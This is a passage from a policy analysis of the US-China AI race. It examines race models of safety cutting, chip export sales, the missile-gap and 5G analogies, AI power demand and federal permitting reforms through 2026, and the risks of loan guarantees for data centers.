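Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore does better by cutting safety when *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake it, or complete safety if that ratio is above 1.

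Close rivalry is dangerous in the model. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity with that lead lowers it to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. If two teams with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If they know both capabilities, the average chance rises to two thirds. Adding teams also raises the risk. When no team knows any capability, going from two teams to five raises it from 50 to 80 percent.

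Critics of the race often cite this model, but it also partly supports the other side. If government help widened the American lead and China did not respond, *Δ* would grow and the leader could be more careful. This is essentially Aschenbrenner's case for a comfortable lead. If China responded by spending more, the lead would stay the same and the enmity might rise, which would make both countries less safe. The model can't be used to predict which would happen, because it fixes each team's capability from the start.

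The model also assumes that there is a single race with a single winner, that each added unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and that all teams feel the same enmity. It leaves out spies, treaties and regulators. It describes what teams would do if they were racing, so it can't be evidence that the United States and China are racing. Neither country is a single team, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, and a government that wanted more safety could regulate all three.

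Later models relax some of these assumptions. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states and varies their knowledge, their enmity and how much speed they lose by being careful. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the time needed to reach AI supremacy is crucial, and developers who ignore safety tend to win when that time is short. This is a problem for anyone who combines short timelines with a request for lighter rules, because in this model the pressure to skip precautions is strongest in a short race.

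### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They argued that both a race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's ambitions for global leadership, and suggested framing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation.

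Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as mostly between American companies. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that the two countries were racing yet. These critics aren't fully independent of one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worked on the paper with Rendall, and the *Transformer* history draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

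The story might become true because people act on it. If Chinese leaders hear that the United States intends to win permanent dominance, they have a reason to pursue AGI even if they didn't want it before. In the 2013 model, race talk raises the enmity and persuades each side that the other is close behind. Transformer reports a small example from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A Chinese participant told an American researcher that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

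Policies may have a stronger effect than words. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that fear of China reaching AGI first helped produce the export controls of October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes what followed as a snowball effect, in which American controls prompt Chinese retaliation, which prompts stricter controls. This is reasonable evidence that the two governments are provoking each other, but not that China has set out to build AGI in response, since its published plans still emphasize AI adoption.

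The main reply to the critique is that China's advances are real. Kimi K3 would be just as good if no American had ever spoken of a race. Chinese officials also treated AI as an international competition in 2017, before most of the American lobbying that *Transformer* describes. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviewed writers who thought the narrative exaggerated China's AI abilities, but that view is hard to maintain now that China lags the US by only a few months.

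The reply and the critique can both be right because they are about different claims. China is a strong competitor in AI and wants to lead the industry. There is much less evidence that its government is racing to AGI to gain permanent dominance, which is the claim that would justify emergency measures.

### Selling chips to the other side

Nvidia makes most of the chips that American companies use to train AI. Huang, its chief executive, has warned that China could win the race. Nvidia has also called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Critics see a contradiction, since a company that feared a Chinese victory would not want to sell China the chips. The same objection applies to the US government, which declared a race for dominance and then approved H200 sales to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

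Some companies that use the race argument have not asked to supply China with AI technology, so this objection doesn't apply to them, though their arguments may have other flaws. Anthropic has consistently asked for tighter export controls. In March 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed barring China from American AI systems and coordinating a global ban on Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack," and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. This position is coherent if AGI is far away, because the benefits of keeping customers dependent build up over many years. Some officials did believe AGI was far away. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called predictions of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events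 had already disproved them.

If AGI is two years away, though, the argument for selling chips is much weaker. China would get the extra computing power at once, while the benefit of keeping it dependent on Nvidia might arrive after the race was over. Supporters of sales can reply that the controls have backfired. Phenomenal World (2025) judged them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. It also thought that American technology firms wanted foreign customers because they had earned as much as they could from the controls. But any boost to China's chip industry would also take more than two years to matter, because such an industry is slow to build.

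The chip sales show that people who talk about winning the race don't all mean the same race, though the sales don't prove that the race is imaginary. A government can't consistently cite imminent AGI to justify emergency help at home while allowing chip exports on the ground that AGI is a long way off.

### The missile gap and the race to 5G

Americans have acted on claims of this kind before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Gaither committee of outside experts warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet threat could become critical by 1959 or early 1960. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years. Intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The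 highest estimates tended to come from the Air Force, which would operate many of the American missiles.

Eisenhower resisted much of the spending but sped up some missile programs. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and as president he asked Congress for more missiles and submarines even after his defense secretary had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. By that September, satellite photographs had helped intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more land-based missiles than the United States had. Historians disagree about how far the American buildup caused the Soviet one, but the race may have begun with the mistaken belief in a missile gap.

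China's AI is easier to check than Soviet missiles were. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test many of the best Chinese models, and several groups have done so. A mistake as large as the missile gap is therefore unlikely when judging the quality of released models, though a mistake about what China intends to do with them is easier to imagine.

The race to build 5G mobile networks is a closer match because companies used it to ask for relief from local rules. In April 2018 CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, published a study that ranked the United States third in readiness for 5G, behind China and South Korea. An earlier study for CTIA had predicted that 5G would bring three million jobs and $500 billion in economic growth. The industry wanted to put up large numbers of small antennas, often on streetlights and utility poles, and complained that cities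 charged too much and took too long to approve them.

The Federal Communications Commission gave the industry most of what it wanted that September, using powers Congress had already granted it. It limited local fees to roughly what the antennas cost a city and treated up to $270 a year per antenna as acceptable. Cities had 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new pole. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the limits on fees and time but struck down part of the order that restricted cities' rules on appearance.

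The warning about China was half right. American and South Korean carriers launched mobile 5G within hours of each other in April 2019, seven months before China's carriers did. China then built a far larger network, with more than four million 5G base stations by the end of 2024. But a lack of mid-band spectrum, the radio frequencies that combine good speed with good range, held American carriers back more than local antenna rules did. The commission finished auctioning a large block of it only in early 2021, and the carriers began using it in January 2022, more than three years after the order on small antennas.

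Falling behind also did less harm than the talk of a race had suggested. Most people use 5G phones for much the same things as their earlier phones, and it is hard to name an important industry that the United States lost because China built more base stations. The order may still have been good policy, since some cities' fees and delays were probably unreasonable. But China's progress was never good evidence that local antenna rules were the obstacle, and it isn't good evidence that power permits or state AI laws are the obstacle now.

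## Power and permits: what was asked, what was granted, and whether power is the constraint

The claim that slow permits are holding back American AI needs evidence about the country's electric power. The companies' figures are a good place to start, though they have changed from one document to the next.

### From 50 gigawatts to 100 a year

In March 2025, Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts of power by 2027. It expected that by then training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, that several American companies would each be training one, and that running the finished models for customers (inference) would require substantially more power.

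Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a report on how the executive branch could speed up construction, gave a looser estimate of at least 50 gigawatts in total by 2028. That date was a year later than before, and the total now included data centers already running. Anthropic also pushed back its forecast for a single training run, to two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028. It assumed that a handful of leading companies would each need five gigawatts, or 20 to 25 gigawatts in total for training, and expected inference to need about as much or more. The one-year change shows that the proposed national target rested on uncertain estimates, though it doesn't discredit the forecast.

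In October 2025, OpenAI asked for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, nearly twice what the country had added in 2024. Lehane meant this to cover the whole economy, including replacements for old plants, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure of 50 gigawatts. His main evidence was the "electron gap" with China.

Capacity is the most a plant can produce at one moment. China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, but more than 350 of those were solar and wind, and a solar farm's average output over a year is usually a quarter of its capacity or less. Most of what the United States added that year was also solar panels and batteries, so China is still well ahead on any measure. Anthropic attributed part of the difference to permits, which typically take three to six months for construction in China. It also wrote that many Chinese officials skirt environmental reviews, and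 that the United States should not copy China's approach.

### How the tools would work

Anthropic argued that the executive branch could do most of what was needed without new laws. Its report is the fullest account of the available tools.

**Environmental review.** An agency can study the general effects of data centers before anyone has chosen a site, then reuse that "programmatic" review for each project. It can also build on older studies. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, finished a review in 2024 that could help with solar projects on more than 30 million acres. Anthropic also wanted more categorical exclusions, faster reviews for projects important to national security, and a narrow exemption, passed by Congress, for data centers on federal sites. Reusing a good study sacrifices little scrutiny, but under an exemption no agency would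 have to look for harm specific to a site.

A developer that leases land from the Defense Department or the Energy Department avoids state and local zoning but has to go through federal environmental review under NEPA. Anthropic thought developers would be much better off this way, because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power to speed up a county's. In the West, developers could also build solar or geothermal plants on nearby federal land.

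The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to fill national defense orders ahead of others. Anthropic argued that connecting a customer to the grid is a service the law covers, so the president could, as a last resort, order a utility to connect a data center for frontier AI training sooner. Under the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can declare an emergency and order a temporary connection, renewing the order every 90 days. Either kind of order can move one project up the queue, but other customers may have to wait longer because neither increases the supply of transformers.

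With a flexible connection, a data center agrees to cut its demand when the grid is busiest, so the utility can connect it before finishing the new lines that full service would require. Lehane pointed to Texas, where grid operators call a version of this "connect and manage."

**Federal siting of power lines.** State regulators approve most new lines, but they have no say over one that stays on federal land. Under a 2005 law, the Energy Department can also become a partner in a private line and then approve the route itself, because state regulators can't rule on a federal project without the federal government's consent. Anthropic had in mind short lines of a few dozen miles. The country built just 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. Anthropic also wanted the department to designate national corridors where it could speed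 up permits, but conceded that the required studies would probably take too long to help by 2028.

### What the government granted

In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites to lease for very large AI data centers. Developers would have to supply the data centers with clean power and meet security conditions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the United States to build faster, objected that the order included no comprehensive plan to speed up permits. IFP also thought gas would have to provide much of the power in the near term, because cleaner round-the-clock sources would take longer to expand.

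President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with his own. He told agencies to identify or create categorical exclusions that would help data centers needing more than 100 megawatts. He also told them to presume that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not by itself bring the project under NEPA. The order favored equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, and left out wind and solar. Anthropic had advised against limiting developers' choice of power source, and thought that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical for the next few years.

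The following day the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It aimed to have data centers running on federal sites by the end of 2027. Even if they opened on schedule, they would add little before the end of the year Anthropic had named in its original request.

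The department has also used its emergency powers to keep old plants open, rather than to connect new data centers. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running past its planned closing date, and it has repeatedly renewed the order. IFP counted 74 coal plants, with 35 gigawatts of capacity, that were due to retire by the end of 2029. Keeping them open is one of the few quick ways to have more power that runs steadily, but it is also among the dirtiest.

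**Connecting large users.** The energy secretary sent FERC his proposal on October 23, 2025. According to the law firm White & Case, he claimed that FERC had authority over any large user that connects directly to the interstate grid, and suggested rules for those of 20 megawatts or more. He wanted final action by April 30, 2026, according to the *FERC docket tracker* from ACEG, a coalition that campaigns for more transmission.

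FERC instead issued orders on June 18 to the six regional grid operators under its authority. Its preliminary finding was that their rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they did not deal adequately with large users (*RTO/ISO Show Cause Orders*, 2026). It asked for changes in five areas, including how operators study requests, who pays for upgrades, and what service flexible users can buy. The orders affect 200 million people in more than 30 states. But FERC left the secretary's own proposal undecided, and *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the agency had stopped short of what the administration wanted.

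The operators filed their proposals on November 16, almost 13 months after the secretary's request. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to northern Illinois, proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to decide on the operators' plans and may not approve them. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that didn't bring matching new generation, saying the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

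Some smaller changes are already in force. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes several:

- PJM can fast-track up to ten power plants a year, each of at least 250 megawatts and able to operate within three years. It expects about ten months from request to agreement. The program ends after 2027.
- The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has a process meant to support decisions on large users within 90 days.
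- The same operator can give large users interruptible service for up to seven years while it builds the upgrades for full service.

At the minimum size, PJM's ten plants would total 2.5 gigawatts a year. The interruptible service probably matters more, because it lets data centers use capacity the grid already has.

Congress acted last, passing a permitting law called the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate approved it 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026. The House approved it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, and Trump signed it two days later. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* called it the biggest overhaul of the federal permitting process in decades.

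The law limits the scope and length of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act, and how long lawsuits can last. It also expands federal authority over certain interstate power lines, requires data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need, and makes it harder for officials to revoke permits (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). Wind and solar developers wanted this last provision because the Trump administration had been obstructing their projects. Lehane had endorsed the SPEED Act, an earlier House bill on NEPA delays, so OpenAI got much of what it had asked for on environmental reviews.

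Trump presented the permitting law as a way to compete with China, according to *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (One News Page, 2026). Its supporters included oil companies, renewable developers, manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. Many of them had wanted easier permits for years, for reasons unrelated to AI. The administration says the law will unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects a dispute over which kinds of energy benefit, since Democrats who backed the law wanted more renewable projects and Trump has not been keen on them.

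The United States added 53 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. Developers had planned more than 60. Early in 2026 the agency reported that they planned to add 86 gigawatts that year, though they will probably fall short again. Most of the new capacity is solar panels and batteries. Even so, developers were planning to build at close to OpenAI's target of 100 gigawatts a year before Congress had passed the permitting law.

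### How much power AI needs

Anthropic collected four outside forecasts for 2028. They came from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the research firm SemiAnalysis, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the government.

| Forecaster | Published | What the figure covers | Gigawatts in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric | 2023 | AI data centers worldwide | 14 to 19 |
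| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | AI computing equipment in the US, without cooling | 56 |
| Berkeley Lab | 2024 | All US data centers | 74 to 132 |
| RAND | 2025 | AI data centers worldwide | 117 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | AI in the US | At least 50 |

Schneider Electric's forecast, the oldest, was much too low. Stanford's AI Index put the world's AI data center capacity at 29.6 gigawatts in its 2026 edition, already well above Schneider's range for 2028. RAND's forecast was closer. It expected 68 gigawatts in 2027 and 117 in 2028, and extending that growth rate back to 2025 gives about 23. If the United States had roughly three quarters of the world's AI capacity, which was its share of the supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues identified, it had about 22 gigawatts. Its capacity would then have to slightly more than double in three years to reach 50 by 2028. Anthropic's figure for the whole industry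 therefore looks reasonable, even if its date for five-gigawatt training runs was too early.

The forecasts overstate the number of power plants required, because data centers rarely run at full capacity. Berkeley Lab assumed they would use about half their capacity on average, so its forecast of 74 to 132 gigawatts means an average draw of 37 to 66 gigawatts, up from about 22 in 2024. This is still very fast growth for a country whose total electricity demand had grown by less than 1 percent a year for two decades.

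### Is power a hard limit?

RAND thought power might be the constraint, and warned in a January 2025 report that American companies would move data centers abroad if they couldn't find enough of it at home. Anthropic wrote that the United States was not on track to meet AI's power needs by 2028. To meet them, utilities would have to cut the wait for connecting new power plants from between four and six years to two or three.

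Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave more direct evidence on a podcast in November 2025. He said his biggest problem was now a shortage of power and of finished buildings close to it, rather than chips, and that Microsoft could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. His statement deserves more weight than a lobbying document because an executive has little reason to tell investors that expensive equipment may sit idle.

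Epoch AI has been less worried about power. In 2024 it compared four possible limits on the growth of AI training through 2030: power, chips, data and the delays in moving information between chips. Power was the tightest limit, but it still allowed a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power was unlikely to hold back American AI much, because AI companies could afford to pay well above the usual price for on-site gas turbines or for solar panels with batteries, and could agree to be flexible about their power use in return for a faster grid connection.

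By IFP's figures, a company can pay several times the normal price for electricity and still be better off if it gets the power sooner. IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 for each H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity costs about 5 percent as much, roughly $560 a year, so doubling its price would raise the total cost by about 5 percent. If the chip had no power for a year, its owner would lose $11,250 worth of use.

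*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, gives the best-known estimate of how much demand the grid could add if new users were flexible. Using hourly demand from 22 regions that cover about 95 percent of the country's peak, they calculated how much constant new demand each region could serve if the new users cut back whenever total demand would have passed the existing peak. Together, the regions could add 76 gigawatts if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly consumption, 98 gigawatts if they gave up 0.5 percent, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1 percent.

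A cut of 0.25 percent equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though in practice a data center would make smaller cuts over more hours. By IFP's figures, the lost time would cost about $28 per chip each year. The capacity in the Duke estimate is larger than Anthropic's 50 gigawatts and requires no new power plants.

The 76-gigawatt estimate is probably too optimistic as a guide to what utilities can connect. Norris and colleagues did not model transmission bottlenecks, so a region may have enough power but no way to get it to a particular data center. Data centers also cluster in a few places, such as northern Virginia, instead of spreading out to match the spare capacity. And a company in the middle of a training run may not want to stop during a heat wave. But even if only a third of the 76 gigawatts were usable, that would be about half of what Anthropic asked for.

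Companies have found ways to build. Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, expected five American data center campuses to reach one gigawatt during 2026. RAND had expected a single training site to need that much in 2028. In his October submission, Lehane described American energy as trapped in a "regulatory chokehold," but he also reported that OpenAI's Stargate project had nearly seven gigawatts planned at six sites and would secure its full commitment of 10 gigawatts ahead of schedule. Securing a site is much easier than powering it, but a company whose plans are ahead of schedule has weak evidence that permits are stopping it. The delayed project he named was a power line in the Midwest that took 13 years, not a data center.

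### Whether permits are the reason

Power can be scarce because of equipment shortages as well as permits. Gas is the obvious source of steady power in the near term, and IFP wrote that a gas plant can take as little as three years to build. But it also cited a report that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. Anthropic put the wait for American-made transformers and circuit breakers at about three years. Faster approvals do not shorten these waits, and could lengthen them if more developers start ordering at once.

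Some of the most damaging delays also come from state and local governments, which the new federal law largely does not affect. Anthropic described state and local zoning as among the most common reasons energy projects fail. The law mainly changes federal reviews, and many data centers on private land never needed one. It should help most with long power lines, pipelines and projects on federal land.

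China has plenty of electricity but not enough advanced chips, so having more power plants does not by itself put it ahead in AI. Nadella's remark shows that power shortages can leave some American chips idle for a time. But there is little evidence that these shortages are delaying the best American models by anything close to the lag of about seven months for Chinese models. A company short of power can give its training runs priority over other uses.

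The fourth premise is therefore partly true for power. Power shortages make AI data centers more expensive, push them to unusual places and delay some of them. Permits are one of several causes of these shortages, and only some of those permits are federal.

### Bills, air and consent

People who live near data centers, or share a grid with them, have other objections, the most common being about electricity bills. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, through an auction, and passes the cost on to customers. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63 percent, of the cost of the auction for 2025–26 to data centers, including some that did not exist yet.

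Companies reply that they will pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need, and in March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a pledge at the White House to do so. Some have also made binding agreements with utilities. Orrick describes one from November 2025 between Amazon and PECO, a Pennsylvania utility, and five more in Illinois. Under such agreements, a developer typically commits to a minimum payment and owes a fee if it pulls out, so that other customers don't have to pay for a line built for a data center that never opened. Judy Chang, a FERC commissioner, warned that separate private deals might not be enough to protect customers, and the new permitting law should make payment for upgrades more consistent.

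But upgrades are only part of a bill. If data centers raise demand faster than developers can build power plants, the price of electricity rises for everyone in the region, even if the data centers have paid for every new wire. Lehane answered that OpenAI would bring new supply and cut its demand at peak hours. This would deal with the problem if most companies did it, so regulators have good reason to require flexibility instead of leaving it to each company.

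The objection about air is strongest where companies avoid the grid. Elon Musk's xAI built its first large data center in Memphis in about four months and powered it partly with gas turbines on trailers. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 turbines on the site, none with an air permit, near neighborhoods that already had poor air. The company said temporary turbines did not need permits. That July the county health department approved 15 turbines, with pollution controls, over the objections of residents and the NAACP. The case shows that a determined company can get power quickly, but that its neighbors may be harmed in the process.

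Flexible demand can also worsen air pollution. Data centers pollute less when they cut their grid use by pausing work, but more when they switch to diesel generators, which run close to homes and often on hot days when the air is already bad. Anthropic wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to make it easier for data centers to run backup generators outside emergencies, and OpenAI wanted uniform rules for those generators. Regulators who reward flexibility should therefore ask how a data center plans to provide it.

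Another question is whether communities can refuse a data center. Local ballot results in November 2026 suggested that many don't want one at all. Federal land appealed to Anthropic partly because building there avoids local zoning, though the company recommended sites where a data center would do little harm to the people nearby. OpenAI promised jobs and training, and said it would become a "net contributor" to the places where it builds. These may be good offers, but a community that can't turn them down hasn't really consented. Several tribal groups opposed the permitting law even after senators changed its provisions on consulting them about historic sites. House Democratic leaders said the law "guts" NEPA and undermines tribal sovereignty, though 46 of their members voted for it.

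A short AI timeline makes these objections seem less important, since losing a race would be worse than a higher bill. But this argument holds only if the approval in question would have decided the race, and no company has shown that for any site.

### Faster permits in exchange for security

Most of the companies' requests would help them without requiring much in return. IFP proposed a trade in which the government would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plant, and the companies would commit to protecting their technology from theft by foreign states. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts each. Over time, the zones might total tens or even hundreds of gigawatts.

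The argument is that American companies spend too little on security for fear of falling behind one another. Protecting a model against the best Chinese state hackers is expensive and slows a company down. The company would bear all of this cost, but much of the benefit would go to the country. If better security were a condition of getting power faster, a company could invest in it and still keep up with its rivals.

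IFP wanted the president to appoint an official to coordinate the work, review the land available, and use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits and relieve equipment shortages. It preferred places where building is easier, such as federal land, old coal sites with grid connections, and areas suited to geothermal power. A geothermal unit of three wells might produce 10 megawatts, so a five-gigawatt zone would need 500 units, or 1,500 wells. IFP thought the oil and gas industry had enough rigs and workers to drill that many in five years, but conceded that nobody had yet shown the newer kind of geothermal plant working at that scale.

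The proposal fits the argument from short timelines better than the companies' requests do, because it treats theft by China as seriously as a shortage of power. Anthropic asked for help with both in March 2025, but as separate items. Biden's order attached some security conditions to the use of federal land, which IFP considered too weak. Trump revoked that order, and his own order offered permitting help without comparable conditions.

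The main difficulty is the government's bargaining power. A company will accept strict security rules only if it can't easily get electricity without them. If it can put gas turbines on private land, or sign a flexible contract with a utility, it may prefer that. Every general improvement in permitting also makes a special zone less attractive, so the law of December 2026 has probably weakened the government's position. AI companies still value federal land, financing and priority for scarce equipment, and the government could still ask for better security in return.

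## Subsidies, tax credits and loan guarantees

By IFP's figures, AI companies spend about 20 times as much on chips and buildings as on electricity, so help with capital costs could be worth far more to them than cheaper power.

### What OpenAI asked for

In March 2025 Lehane endorsed several ideas for financing data centers that he said the Trump administration had already proposed. They included a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), government commitments to buy computing capacity, tax credits, loans and other "credit enhancement" (measures that make a company's debt safer for lenders). He argued that raising capital was hardest for newcomers competing with large, established cloud companies. But he also wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were already waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure around the world, and that China would attract the money if the United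 States was slow. By that argument, the government's role is to steer existing capital to the United States.

Lehane's October request was more specific. He wanted Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to chip suppliers, makers of grid equipment, AI server production and AI data centers. Congress created this tax credit in 2022 to bring chip factories back to the United States, and it now covers 35 percent of what a company invests. OpenAI's Stargate project was planning over $400 billion of investment in three years. The credit would have been worth about $140 billion if all of that had qualified, though the eligibility rules would probably have excluded some of it.

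Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of things like transformers and copper, not for AI companies, a distinction that became important nine days later.

### Who pays if it goes wrong

| Form of help | What the government does | What the public pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Cuts a company's tax by a share of what it invests | That share of the investment, whether or not the project succeeds |
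| Grant | Pays part of the cost | The whole grant |
| Loan | Lends money on easier terms than a bank would | The interest it gives up, plus anything the borrower fails to repay |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't | Nothing if the borrower repays, and possibly most of the debt if it doesn't |
| Purchase commitment | Promises to buy computing capacity | The agreed price, even if computing gets cheaper or agencies don't need it |
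| Sovereign wealth fund | Buys shares | Any fall in their value, in exchange for any gain |

Loan guarantees are the easiest of these to mistake for free help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to borrow $10 billion for five years to build a data center. Lenders worry that it will default, so they ask for 9 percent interest. If the government guarantees the loan, they accept 5 percent. The company saves $400 million a year, or $2 billion over five years.

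Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the company defaults when the loan falls due, and that the building and its aging chips would then sell for $4 billion. The government would have to pay the other $6 billion. Its expected loss is 20 percent of that, or $1.2 billion.

The company gains $800 million more than the public expects to lose, because private lenders charge extra for bearing uncertainty. Taxpayers now bear that uncertainty without being paid for it. The government could charge the company a $1.2 billion fee, which would cover the government's expected losses and still leave the company better off.

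An average is also a poor guide when many loans could fail at once. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, or a new design made older chips nearly worthless, data centers across the country would be in trouble at the same time. With a hundred loans like this one, worth $1 trillion in all, the public would most likely lose nothing but could lose $600 billion in one bad year.

A government loan guarantee for AI data centers is partly a bet on the company's AI timeline. Shareholders keep the profits if powerful AI arrives on schedule, but taxpayers may have to repay the loans if it arrives ten years late.

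### The "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company was seeking support from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources, according to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*. She spoke of a "backstop," a guarantee that would allow the financing to happen. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly," according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to Altman.

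Friar retracted this the same evening in a post, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Hours later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Officials confirmed on November 7 that the idea was not under consideration (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

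Warren pointed out that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI but not industry-wide guarantees, which would also benefit OpenAI. His denial is also hard to reconcile with the March letter, since a guarantee is one of the most common forms of the "credit enhancement" that Lehane endorsed for data centers. But Warren overstated her case. In an earlier letter to the White House, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that OpenAI had asked for guarantees or grants that could prop up its own data centers. Lehane's October request was for guarantees and grants to manufacturers, which would have helped OpenAI only indirectly.

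Warren's larger fear was that OpenAI would become so closely tied to the economy that the government would have to rescue it. The company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though its annualized revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, and its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. Annualized revenue has since grown quickly, to about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported that it had barely changed in two months.

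Two days after Friar's remark, and before either of Warren's letters, the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025) that no technology company is too big to fail and that the comparison with banks is mistaken. He is probably right about OpenAI itself. A failing bank can freeze its customers' money, whereas a failed AI company would leave behind data centers that a rival could buy and run. The lenders are a greater concern, because heavy losses on data center debt could spread to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

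By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was looking to a private company for the kind of guarantee Friar had described. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of financing so that OpenAI could lease a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would rely on Nvidia's (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). The companies were separately discussing up to $350 billion in financing for the chips.

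Critics called the arrangement circular because Nvidia would be helping a customer buy Nvidia's own chips. It would be better for taxpayers than a federal guarantee, since Nvidia's shareholders would bear any loss. But because Nvidia profits from the sale, it may accept risks that a neutral insurer would refuse. A collapse in demand for AI would also cut Nvidia's income just as lenders called on the guarantee.

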